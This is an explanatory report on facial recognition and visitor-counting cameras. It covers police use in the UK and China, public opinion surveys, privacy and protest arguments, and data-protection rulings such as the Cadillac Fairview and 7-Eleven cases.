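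Retrospective searches may also get less attention than cameras on the street. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited five police forces and found better compliance for live recognition than for retrospective (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). Passers-by can see a police camera van and its warning sign, but someone whose face is in a recording has no obvious way of knowing that police searched it.

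### Uses that widened after installation

In 2016 San Diego's city council approved a network of streetlights with cameras and sensors, which were supposed to count vehicles and pedestrians and help the city manage traffic and parking. The city installed more than 3,000 of them. Police began using the video in criminal investigations in 2018, and by 2020 the streetlights mainly served the police, the local news site Voice of San Diego reported. The mayor ordered the city to switch them off that year. This shift to police use did not require face recognition, because the streetlights stored video that police could request.

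London's Metropolitan Police already used custody images to identify people in recordings, and it is now testing their use on people officers meet in person. In June 2026 the force stated on its website that it did not use operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone on the spot to find out who they are. In November it began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can do this with mobile phones, without the person's consent. The phones search about a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), which cites The Independent. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that the trial permits "intrusive scans of people's faces without their consent".

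Live cameras have also spread from Croydon to the West End without a change of purpose. The police are still looking for people on a watchlist, but in more places and more often. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, has tracked the force's use of the technology since the first trials, and her *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) offers an alternative to the force's own account. Someone assessing a proposed system should ask whether it could be put to new uses and whether it could spread, since a rule that limits cameras to one purpose doesn't limit their number.

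Individual employees can also misuse data, even when its official purpose stays the same and the organisation has no plan to track anyone. Automatic number-plate readers store a plate, a camera and a time, much like the rows in the shopping centre's database. In the same November issue, Crow's Nest counted four officers who had been charged or had resigned over misuse of such data. Four cases are too few to show how common misuse is. A shopping centre's staff could look up a former partner's visits in the same way.

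### Monitoring a whole group

Besides flagging particular people on a watchlist, software can flag everyone who appears to belong to a certain group, or record the movements of much of a region's population. There is evidence that China has done both to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group from the northwestern region of Xinjiang.

In April 2019 Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that police in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. The software judged this by appearance and kept records of Uyghurs' movements for later searches. Mozur relied on interviews, police databases and government procurement documents, which showed that police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such software. Procurement documents are good evidence of what police wanted to buy, but weaker evidence of what they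 used. The 500,000 checks can include many checks of the same resident.

Software can infer race from face templates as well as from photographs, so an operator with a database of unnamed visitors could also search it for people who seem to belong to one ethnic group, though the software would sometimes be wrong.

A data leak provides evidence of tracking on a larger scale. In February 2019 the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found an unprotected online database belonging to SenseNets, a face recognition company in Shenzhen. Reuters reported that it held names, identity card numbers and birth dates for more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. It also held about 6.7 million location records from 24 hours, or about 2.7 per person, with labels such as "mosque", "hotel" and "internet cafe".

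The database was structured much like the shopping centre's nine rows, except that it identified people by name and identity card number. A simple query could have counted the different people in it. The leak shows that the company held these records, but not how the authorities used each one.

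## The arguments for and against on privacy and civil liberties

A shop's visitor records are similar to SenseNets' database, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should object to the shop. Some objections to face recognition apply to almost any camera, while others apply only if the system keeps templates or attaches names to them. Most of the public debate is about police use, and not all of its arguments apply to a system that only counts people.

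### What supporters point to

Supporters of police use point first to arrests. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the UK's Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called the technology "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". The ministry cites the arrests in Croydon and a 21% fall there in offences linked to violence against women and girls, again without comparing Croydon with similar areas. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching civil orders or notification requirements.

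The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition*, a guide for the public, describes a 15-year-old who refused to tell officers who he was. They believed he was missing, identified him with a phone app and took him to safety. In another case, police matched security footage of a man who had tried to attack a woman to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier, and arrested him within 48 hours. He is now in prison for life. This case also gives a reason to keep photographs for a long time. A ministry that favours the technology chose both examples, so they show what it can do but not how often it produces such results.

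Supporters add that live recognition intrudes very little on the privacy of most passers-by, because police delete the data of anyone whose face doesn't produce a match. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes deployments as "targeted, intelligence-led, time-bound, and geographically limited", with signs to inform the public.

A distinct count can help improve bus timetables and event planning, and it can save the cost of manual surveys. It contributes little to crowd safety, for which organisers need a head count. It also doesn't find wanted or missing people, so its operator can't claim those benefits. Arresting a rapist may justify an intrusion on privacy that producing a more accurate visitor figure doesn't.

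### How much public support there is

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on public opinion in England and Wales. In January 2025, researchers invited 9,676 people from a randomly recruited panel to take an online survey, and 3,920 people aged 16 or over responded. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and region.

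When asked to what extent they "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing", 64% of survey respondents supported it, most of them mildly, and 11% opposed it. Respondents then read descriptions of four uses and said how acceptable each was.

| What the police do | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search police photographs for a suspect pictured at a crime scene | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
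| Scan passers-by from a van to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Scan passers-by from a van to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Photograph someone in the street to check their identity | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

In the ministry's summary, 88% of respondents accept live recognition for finding suspects, but that figure includes everyone who answered "sometimes". Only 59% found it always or usually acceptable. Some of those who answered "sometimes" may want much stricter limits than the police now observe.

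Of people who trusted the police completely, 81% supported the technology, compared with 30% of those who didn't trust them at all. Three quarters of respondents thought it made catching criminals easier, but only 23% said it made them feel safer. The most common worry selected from a list was misuse or hacking (68%), followed by false identification (49%), and 46% were concerned about a lack of control over what data the police collect.

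Later polls found similarly mixed views. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026) reported that 64% of 970 adults supported 40 new police vans with live recognition, and 17% opposed them. McDonald's *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (2026) reported on an Opinium poll three months later, in which over three in five people feared being wrongly implicated and almost 60% saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance state. The two polls don't necessarily conflict, since someone can want the vans and still worry about them. The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) describes three London discussion groups with 36 participants, most of whom supported more police technology if it was effective, proportionate and accountable.

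National surveys are less informative about minorities. The Home Office's sample included 207 Black respondents, so a percentage for that group has a margin of error of at least 7 points either way. White respondents were more likely to support police use, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. The government therefore held discussions with under-represented groups, who might not answer an ordinary consultation, and published the findings as *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue*. These discussions matter because a majority can approve of a practice that mostly harms other people. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists the survey and the dialogue among the evidence for its planned law.

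These results don't show public support for use by retailers, because the questions were about the police. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), an older survey of 4,109 UK adults, also covered companies and found that people didn't trust the private sector with the technology.

### Being seen and being remembered

A shopper on a busy street can be seen by hundreds of strangers and still be anonymous, because they soon forget her face and none of them could later tell anyone where she had been. A system that keeps templates of faces can recognise her when she appears on camera again. In its petition *I oppose facial recognition*, the British civil liberties organisation Liberty objects to police technology "capable of identifying and tracking any one of us".

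Supporters of face recognition usually argue that nobody can expect privacy in a public place, and that a camera only does what an attentive person could do. Anyone may look at a passer-by, shopkeepers recognise their regulars, and a police officer may stand on a corner and watch.

This argument answers objections to a head count, in which people are seen but not remembered, but it is weak when a system keeps templates, because no shopkeeper can remember 5,000 faces a day. Watching people used to require so many staff that governments rarely did it on a large scale. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) cites the exception of East Germany, whose secret police at their peak had over 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers. Software removes most of the need for staff, and so removes a limit on surveillance that protected people even without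 a law.

People also seem to distinguish between public places. In the Home Office survey, 81% accepted live recognition at airports and 61% in shopping centres and high streets, but only 38% near places of worship and 37% in residential streets. Strangers can see a person's face in all of these places, so visibility alone doesn't explain these differences.

### Harmless sightings that add up

One sighting usually reveals little, but several together can reveal someone's religion, health or politics. Suppose a shop's camera also covers the door of a dialysis clinic. One adult in 1,000 in the town is a patient who attends every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and anyone else has a 5% chance of passing on a given day. After three sightings on those days, the chance that the person is a patient is:

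0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.89

| Days on which the camera sees the person | Chance that they are a patient |
|---|---|
| Monday | 2% |
| Monday and Wednesday | 29% |
| Monday, Wednesday and Friday | 89% |

The calculation assumes that other people pass at random. Someone who works next door would also appear on all three days, so an insurer or employer who relied on the records would draw the wrong conclusion. Aggregating records can therefore harm people through false inferences as well as accurate ones.

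Combining face records with other data makes such inferences easier. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) warns of systems that join live facial recognition to digital tracking and mass databases. Police have already combined several kinds of surveillance without relying on face recognition. According to ICNL's *Surveillance technology*, police in Phoenix, Arizona, used cameras, number-plate readers and drones to follow the leaders of a peaceful Black Lives Matter protest for hours, waiting for a pretext to arrest them.

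An operator may argue that phones and bank cards already reveal as much. This is often true, but people can leave a phone at home or pay in cash. The operator could answer the privacy objection better by deleting the place and time of each sighting, which would make it impossible to infer from the records that someone visited a clinic.

### Staying away from protests and places of worship

Face recognition may change what people do even before anyone misuses the data. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, argues that people who know they are under surveillance may avoid protests or distance themselves from certain groups. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024) examine this "chilling effect" on the right to peaceful assembly.

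On 16 May 2026, UK police used live facial recognition in a protest setting for the first time, at an anti-immigration protest in London. In Big Brother Watch's *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026), Jake Hurfurt said it would "put many people off expressing their views". The Home Office survey suggests that most people accept this use, since 64% chose protests and demonstrations as acceptable locations. But the survey measured the views of the whole public, so it doesn't show whether people who would otherwise attend a protest might stay away.

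Some studies ask people what they would do, and others measure what happened.

| Study | People or events studied | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Over 500 students at two Chinese universities | Stated intention | Reading about digital surveillance reduced willingness to protest |
| Home Office | 3,920 adults in England and Wales | Stated intention | 21% would avoid or consider avoiding an area with live recognition |
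| Beraja and colleagues | Unrest across China | Recorded events | Police purchases of facial recognition reduced later unrest |
| *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* | 136,330 protests in China | Recorded events | Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests |

Xu had students read about an issue on their campus, randomly assigning them to a version with digital surveillance, surveillance by human informers, or no surveillance. Reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to express political views and to protest. They were less willing to protest mainly because they expected fewer others to take part, so surveillance may deter even people who aren't afraid of it themselves. Informers also damaged the government's legitimacy and people's trust in each other, whereas digital surveillance had only a small effect on trust and no clear effect on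 legitimacy. Xu concludes that digital surveillance can spread without much resistance. The experiment was about digital surveillance in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of face recognition.

The Home Office asked people whether police use of live recognition in a public area would affect whether they entered it. Most (67%) said it would make no difference, 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. Members of ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid it or consider doing so. The question wasn't about protests, and people don't always do what they predict.

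Police often buy surveillance technology because there has been unrest, so a direct comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Both studies of recorded events had to account for this. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after local unrest. To avoid the problem, it used weather conditions that tend to lead to unrest and that police can't influence. These conditions led to less unrest in places where police had already acquired more facial recognition. AI bought by other government bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or more modern cities. But police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the cameras may explain part of the reduction.

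*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented in August 2026, tried to separate the effect of cameras on protests from that of facial recognition. Its researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of protests. Cameras reduced protests only within about 200 metres, in the most heavily monitored places, and some protests may have moved a little further away. The number of cameras in a city had no reliable effect on its total number of protests. Facial recognition capacity was strongly associated with fewer protests across a city, especially where there were many cameras. The researchers attribute this to police using facial recognition to find organisers before a protest grows. If so, some protests are missing because police prevented them, rather than because people were too frightened to join.

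Rest of World's *The changing face of protest* describes how Moscow police used face recognition to match an activist named Zhivtsova to a photograph from an earlier arrest at an anti-war protest. They held her for several hours on the day of another demonstration, which she hadn't planned to attend.

There is much less evidence from democracies. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance tech heightens chilling effects for disabled protestors* acknowledges that there may not yet be extensive evidence of how these tools affect protesters. There is some testimony. ASIS International, for example, quotes a Brooklyn imam who said that some worshippers prayed at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. In 1972, the US Supreme Court sharply restricted legal claims based only on fear of surveillance, according to *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*. Such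 fear can still keep people at home even when courts will not act on it.

No study in the table tested a counting system, but Xu's students reacted to a description of surveillance, which suggests that people's beliefs about a camera matter. Protesters can't tell whether a camera above a square keeps face templates or only counts heads, so even a harmless counter might deter some of them. An organiser who wants to know the size of a march can avoid much of this problem by having people count heads in photographs and then delete the photographs.

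### Who is watched, stopped and arrested

Face recognition wrongly matches people from some groups more often than others. A police inspectorate report of November 2026 on retrospective searches in the UK found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators also didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

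A match needs further investigation because even software that rarely confuses two people can produce many false matches when it searches a large collection. Suppose police search a million photographs with software that falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million, and half of the culprits they are looking for are in the collection. If the software finds every culprit who is there, 100 searches produce 50 correct matches and about 100 false ones, so only about a third of the matches are correct. Comparing the two pictures by eye is a weak safeguard because the software selects people who look alike, so an alibi or a phone record is much better evidence.

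*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which found that American police often arrested the most likely match without investigating first. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) mentions a US case in which police arrested a Black man after an incorrect match. A mistaken alert from a live camera may be easier to correct, since the officer can check the person's identity on the spot. The BBC has reported that false alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras led to no arrests, although the people stopped still had to account for themselves.

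The government has responded with a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which police forces can start using in 2027. It says independent tests found the algorithm to be highly accurate and without bias. The algorithm could prevent many mistaken arrests, but it wouldn't change where police put cameras or whom they search for.

Police have good reasons to put cameras in high-crime areas, and the public is more accepting of them there. Of the Home Office's respondents, 45% found live recognition always acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 14% in low-crime areas. Residents of high-crime areas benefit most if crime falls, but they also pass the cameras every day, though most are not suspected of anything. The benefits can be unequal too. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* describes a study in China in which cameras made local residents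 feel safer but had no such effect on migrants.

Watchlists and photo collections reflect earlier police decisions. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, that group will be overrepresented in custody photographs, and even perfect software will pick out its members more often. Inspectors found that police forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

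A correct match can also lead to a stop without an arrest. Judging by the Notting Hill figures, police stopped 79 registered sex offenders whom they didn't arrest for a breach. Supporters can reasonably call this useful supervision of people who pose a risk. Whether such stops are fair depends on who is on the watchlist and what officers do next, and the software's error rate doesn't measure either.

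For a commercial counter, unequal errors usually mean an inaccurate total rather than an arrest.

### A face can't be left at home

People can turn off a phone, refuse a loyalty card or change a password, but they can't do the same with their faces. Zhivtsova had changed her hair from faded blue to bright teal between the two photographs, but the police still trusted the match. The Flaw's *Protest Surveillance Technology* reports that many student protesters now wear masks, sunglasses and scarves to avoid identification. Few shoppers would do this to avoid being counted.

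A person's face may also reveal things they didn't mean to share. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation* (2023) reports that stable facial features carry some information about whether someone is liberal or conservative, even when researchers control for demographics and self-presentation. The researchers conclude that people have less control over their privacy than earlier work suggested. A pattern across many faces doesn't make a guess about one person reliable, but an operator could still act on that guess.

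Operators reply that they put up signs and that anyone who objects can go elsewhere. This argument is stronger for one shop among many than for the only pharmacy in town or the main exit of a station. It also assumes that people understand the signs. A shopper who reads "cameras in operation" doesn't learn from it that the system will recognise her next week. In the Home Office survey, 11% of people had never heard of police using facial recognition, and another 22% knew hardly anything about it.

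The police have a stronger argument, because asking suspects for consent would defeat the purpose. Societies allow many police powers without individual consent, provided that the law limits them. Liberty accepts part of this reasoning. It wants a ban on live recognition, but it also lists the limits it would want without one, including independent approval, 14 days' public notice, and searches only for people suspected of serious crimes, threats to life or safety, and certain victims or missing people. A shop that counts visitors can't use the same defence as the police, because it has no similar need to avoid asking. It could offer an opt-in count through an app, although people who agree may not be typical of all its visitors.

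### Who controls the data later

The people in a database have to trust whoever holds it, including future owners, employees and governments. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used facial recognition to search driver's licence photographs for undocumented immigrants, as *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* notes. Applicants had given their photographs to get a licence, and deleting their own copies would not have prevented the search.

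Public opinion can also be out of date by the time a system exists. In late 2022, Karpa and Rochlitz asked Americans about a hypothetical government platform that combined facial recognition with other data to identify and prosecute people. They told some respondents that it could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest. Karpa writes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that immigration agents now scan people's faces in the field with an app.

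Supporters of regulation reply that the risk of misuse justifies stronger rules rather than a ban. Gikay (2026) proposes independent oversight and stricter authorisation for more intrusive uses. The British government plans a code for private companies and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. These measures could prevent much misuse, particularly if the watchdog can inspect systems without waiting for a complaint.

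Rules work only if people follow them, and a later government can change them. British forces failed to delete custody images that were already subject to rules. Deleting data protects people even if the operator later changes its mind. But many operators may never misuse the data they keep, as the lack of evidence against the Canadian malls suggests. Whoever approves a system must decide how much to rely on the operator's good conduct when a shorter retention period would make that reliance unnecessary.

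### Which arguments apply to a count

The table compares a head count that deletes each image immediately, a count of distinct people that keeps numbered templates, and a system that links templates to names.

| Argument | Head count that keeps nothing | Numbered templates | Templates with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of anonymity in public | Hardly applies, since nothing recognises the person later | Applies | Applies most strongly |
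| Aggregation | Doesn't apply | Applies if the records include places and times | Applies, and others can act on the result more easily |
| Deterrence | Applies if people believe the camera recognises them | Plausible, but untested for counting systems | Has the best evidence, mostly from China |
| Unequal burden | Applies to camera placement and to miscounts | Also applies to errors in recognising people | Also applies to mistaken stops and arrests |
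| Lack of consent | Applies weakly, because the camera still captures the face | Applies | Applies |
| Later use | Applies only if someone changes the system | Applies for as long as the templates exist | Applies, with no need to identify people first |

Police live recognition links templates to names for people on the watchlist but keeps almost nothing about everyone else. Immediate deletion protects ordinary passers-by from later searches and largely removes the concern about aggregation for them. The arguments about consent, deterrence and where the cameras are still apply, because the software has to check every face.

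Suppliers cannot answer most of these privacy arguments by citing a low error rate. Better accuracy reduces mistaken stops and arrests and makes counts fairer between groups, but this eases only part of the unequal burden. It can also strengthen other objections, because a system that never confuses one person with another keeps a more complete record of where each has been. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, therefore opposes police use of face recognition "whether it is fully accurate or not".

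## When data protection law treats a count as biometric identification

Data protection laws cover information about people who are identified or could be. Operators who count distinct visitors can argue that these laws don't apply because they record each visitor only as a number. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have mostly rejected this defence when the number comes from a face, though some courts have been more sympathetic.

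If the records are about identifiable people, the operator must justify collecting them, tell people about the collection, and delete the records when they are no longer needed. If the law also treats the records as biometric identification, stricter rules apply. These usually require consent, which is hard to get from everyone who walks through a door.

### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive kinds, including biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless one of its exceptions applies. The operator also needs a legal basis under Article 6.

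The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has explained how this works for cameras. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019), finalised in January 2020 after a public consultation, set three conditions for Article 9 to apply:

- Nature of the data: they relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking.
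- Technical processing: software has measured those characteristics. Ordinary video footage doesn't meet this condition.
- Purpose: the operator uses the result to identify a person uniquely.

A system that computes face templates clearly meets the first two conditions, so any dispute is about its purpose. Under the guidelines, a shop that chooses advertisements by estimating customers' age and sex falls outside Article 9, provided it doesn't create templates to identify individuals. Article 9 does apply to a system meant to detect when someone, such as a visitor to a shopping mall, re-enters an area or moves to another one. The guidelines classify this as biometric identification because the system aims to recognise people.

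That example concerns repeated advertising, but software that counts distinct people also has to detect that a person has come back, which is the operation the guidelines describe. This is true even if the count produces only a total and never affects how the shop treats anyone. The guidelines don't bind courts, but an operator who ignores them is likely to have trouble with a regulator.

| System | Does it recognise a returning person? | Does Article 9 apply under the guidelines? |
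|---|---|---|
| Head count without templates | No | No |
| Age and sex estimates without templates | No | No |
| Distinct count from stored face templates | Yes | Yes, by the same reasoning as for re-entry |
| Recognition of volunteers that also scans everyone else | Yes, for the volunteers | Yes, for everyone it scans |

The rest of the GDPR may still apply to systems outside Article 9. A camera that records recognisable people collects personal data even if its software only counts them.

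### What consent would require

For private companies, the most likely exception is explicit consent. The EDPB doesn't accept that people make their biometric data public by walking in front of a camera. It also considers a shop's face recognition system unlawful if the system captures visitors who haven't consented, even if it deletes their templates as quickly as possible.

This makes even a voluntary scheme difficult. If a hotel wants to recognise important guests who have signed up, its camera has to scan every guest to find them, so the hotel needs every guest's consent. For a concert hall, the guidelines suggest separate entrances with and without face recognition. People who refuse must be able to get in without extra cost or inconvenience.

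A shopping centre could build such an entrance, but it would count only volunteers. A city might instead hope to use Article 9's exception for statistics, but that exception requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned.

People can also ask for a copy of their data. In the guidelines' example of a mall with 30,000 visitors a day, a person who wants footage of themselves should say when they passed the camera, to within about an hour, because the operator might otherwise have to search far too much video. An operator with a searchable database of templates could find the person from a photograph, so it would have less reason to say it can't locate their records.

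### Is singling someone out the same as identifying them?

According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the Board assumes in its guidelines, without saying so, that singling a person out is the same as identifying them. Under this contested assumption, a system identifies Ana when it can distinguish her from every other visitor, even if nobody knows her name.

Zwenne (2024), a law professor at Leiden, argues the opposite, that singling someone out is not yet identification. He gives the example of a suspect who refuses to say who she is. The case file uses a number in place of her name, and she is an anonymous suspect under Dutch criminal law, even though the police know which person they mean.

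The example shows that a person can be numbered without being identified, but it doesn't settle the question for a face database. The GDPR also protects people who haven't been identified but could be, and its preamble lists singling out among the means to consider when deciding whether someone is identifiable. An outsider can't learn who a suspect is from a file number alone, but a face template can lead to a name once someone compares it with a labelled photograph of the same person.

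More recent case law makes the answer depend partly on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the people. The ruling could help a supplier that receives only daily totals or codes it can't link to anyone, but it is much less help to an operator that holds searchable face templates, because photographs to match them against are easy to find.

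### The Canadian mall directories

The Canadian investigation began after someone posted a photograph on Reddit in July 2018 of a directory screen at a Calgary mall displaying code with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated together. Cadillac Fairview argued that they had no jurisdiction over the cameras because the software collected no personal information. The company said it kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender.

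The investigators extracted records from a directory and obtained the contractor's database. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported that the database held about five million face templates as well as the estimates of age and gender. Each template was stored with a random number, the time, the mall, and identifiers for the directory and camera. The software had overwritten each photograph within milliseconds, but during testing at two malls the company had also recorded 16 hours of video, some of it with sound. The company said it hadn't known the database existed, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (2020).

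The commissioners ruled that the company had collected personal information. The photographs qualified even though they were kept for only milliseconds. The templates were biometric information, because each came from a particular person and the software used it to distinguish that person from others. Estimates of age and gender would not be personal information by themselves, but these were stored with a template, a place and a time. The commissioners concluded that this combination created more than a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the person, although they found no evidence that anyone had tried.

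In their view, shoppers should have given express consent before the camera captured their faces. The company relied instead on its 5,000-word privacy policy, which mentioned, about 2,300 words in, cameras that monitor foot traffic. Stickers at the mall entrances referred visitors to the policy but described the video recording as being for "safety and security". When an investigator asked for the policy at a guest services desk, the employee seemed confused.

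Cadillac Fairview disagreed with the findings. It had already switched off the software, and it deleted the data it didn't need for legal purposes, so the commissioners, who found the complaint well-founded, considered it resolved. They had also asked the company to promise to get express opt-in consent if it ever used the technology again. It refused, calling the request speculative, and promised only "adequate consent" in line with the law and official guidelines.

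The same report reached the opposite conclusion about phones. In 19 malls, Cadillac Fairview's wifi network detected visitors' devices, and a contractor used the devices' network addresses to measure how long people stayed, track which routes they took, and recognise returning visitors, or at least their phones. The contractor hashed each address and then replaced the hash with a random identifier. It could locate a phone only to within a zone containing several shops. Toronto's Eaton Centre, for example, had 29 zones.

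The commissioners accepted that these records were not personal information, because there was no serious possibility of linking them to a phone's owner. At first they believed the company was linking locations to the accounts of shoppers who logged in to the wifi with a name and email address, but they dropped this finding when the contractor confirmed that the company wasn't. They noted that device addresses could be personal information in other circumstances.

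The commissioners therefore gave more weight to how easily a record could lead to a person than to whether it revealed a return visit. They considered faces especially sensitive because anyone can compare a template with the many photographs online. The distinction is reasonable, but the phone finding also depended on the contractor keeping its systems separate and honouring its contract, since the hash alone would not have been enough.

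### Why the shoppers' lawsuit failed

Two shoppers, Joshua Cleaver and Curtis Kieres, tried to bring a class action over the cameras. In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025), Justice Forth of the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to let it proceed and called the data anonymous, contradicting the commissioners.

The rules of evidence largely explain this. The judge admitted the commissioners' report as context but not as proof that its findings were true. The shoppers' technical expert had based his account of how the software handled faces on that report, so the judge gave those opinions no weight either. That left only the company's expert, the computer scientist Richard Zhang, with usable evidence on whether the cameras had recorded faces and created biometric information, and he said they had not.

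Zhang argued that templates are not unique to a person, because two strangers can have similar ones. He tested this by computing a template from each of 35 photographs of the two men and looking for the closest of the five million in the database. For Cleaver, who had visited a mall in Vancouver, none of the 15 closest templates came from British Columbia. Kieres had visited the Calgary mall between 9 and 12 July 2018, but his closest matches dated from 13 and 21 July. Zhang concluded that every match was false.

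This is evidence that a search of the whole database would often find the wrong person. It doesn't show that the database was useless for finding someone whose visit was partly known. The shoppers' expert found that only 1,503 records matched men in the estimated age range of 38 to 53 at the Calgary mall on the four days of Kieres's trip. Suppose the software falsely matches one pair of strangers in 10,000:

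| Records searched | Expected number of false matches |
|---|---|
| All 5,061,324 | About 506 |
| The 1,503 from the right mall, dates and age group | About 0.15 |

A match in the smaller group would be much stronger evidence. Zhang replied that even a single remaining record couldn't be confirmed as Kieres, because false matches were so common. That would be right if the true error rate were very high, but his experiment searched the whole database, where some false matches are almost inevitable. The test also assumed that the men's faces were in the database, which nobody had established.

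Zhang also told the court that nobody could recover a face from a template. The attacks on FaceNet templates described earlier have since made this claim unreliable.

A company that wants to count distinct visitors can't easily use Zhang's defence. Templates too imprecise to recognise Cleaver from a photograph may also be too imprecise to recognise him when he returns, in which case the count will be wrong.

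The shoppers lost their appeal on 21 August 2026. One ground for the refusal had been that a class action was not the best way to resolve the dispute. *BCCA* (Mach, 2026) reports that the shoppers hadn't challenged this ground, which the Court of Appeal said was enough to defeat the appeal. *BC Court Of Appeal* (Booth, 2026) quotes the court's further finding that the material provided "no basis in fact" for the claim that the companies had recorded faces or biometric information. The courts also saw no evidence that anyone had suffered harm.

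The decisions make it harder to sue over such systems in British Columbia, especially without an expert who has examined the software. But they concern only whether a class action could go ahead on the evidence presented. They neither establish that face templates are always anonymous nor overturn the commissioners' findings.

### 7-Eleven's survey tablets

The Australian 7-Eleven case is closer to a distinct count, because the software compared faces to detect customers who had already answered the survey. The tablets held the photographs for about 20 seconds before uploading them to a server, which kept them for seven days. The templates had no deletion date, although the company said that attempts to match them failed after 24 hours.

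7-Eleven argued that neither the photographs nor the templates were personal information, because it didn't use them to identify, monitor or track anyone. It didn't combine them with other customer data, and most of the contractor's employees who could see the photographs saw only blurred versions. Each upload also produced a different template, even when the photograph was the same.

Falk, then Australia's privacy commissioner, rejected these arguments. In her view, a person is generally identified when they are "distinguished" from all other members of a group, whether a person or a machine does this. The software used each template as an identifier to check whether the same customer had answered more than once, so the customers were reasonably identifiable. Because the comparison was automatic and based on their faces, she also classified it as biometric identification, which made the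 data sensitive information under Australian law.

This reasoning would cover almost any count of distinct people based on their faces, even if the operator compared faces for less than a day, in one place, without wanting to know who anyone was.

One of the notices at the company's shop entrances told customers that by entering they agreed to "facial recognition cameras capturing and storing" their image. Falk decided that this was not valid consent. Nothing on or near the tablet mentioned face templates, and the notices could have led customers to think the cameras were for security. Although 7-Eleven had no direct access to the templates, she also held it responsible for what its contractor collected, because the contractor acted for 7-Eleven's purposes and under its contract.

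Consent alone would not have been enough, because Australian law also requires the collection to be reasonably necessary. According to a news release from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2021), Falk accepted that improving customers' experience was a legitimate aim but found that the benefits were "not proportional to the impact on privacy". Bloch, Hall and Brown note in *A tale of two OAIC investigations* that the company had other ways to detect false answers or learn about its customers, such as asking more survey questions. The company also hadn't carried out a privacy impact assessment, which could have set out its reasons for using faces.

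Falk ordered the company to destroy the templates within 90 days and not to repeat the conduct. 7-Eleven accepted the decision, according to the trade publication C-Store, and said it had promptly disabled the feature.

In April 2023, 7-Eleven told the OAIC that its contractor had accidentally switched face recognition back on in 54 shops while maintaining the tablets. An automatic setting on new devices had caused the error. The tablets photographed customers for about 12 months before anyone noticed, capturing 45,874 images. The company and its contractor disabled face recognition centrally, so that the settings on a single tablet couldn't turn it back on, and set up an hourly check of every device. The OAIC then accepted that the reactivation was an accident and closed the case without further action.

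A regulator or councillor who approves a camera on condition that its recognition feature stays off should ask for a similar check. In this case, the feature ran unnoticed for a year despite an explicit legal order and the company's promise.

### Counting phones instead of faces

Phone counting raises the question of singling people out without any biometric data. Regulators have disagreed about it, and so have courts.

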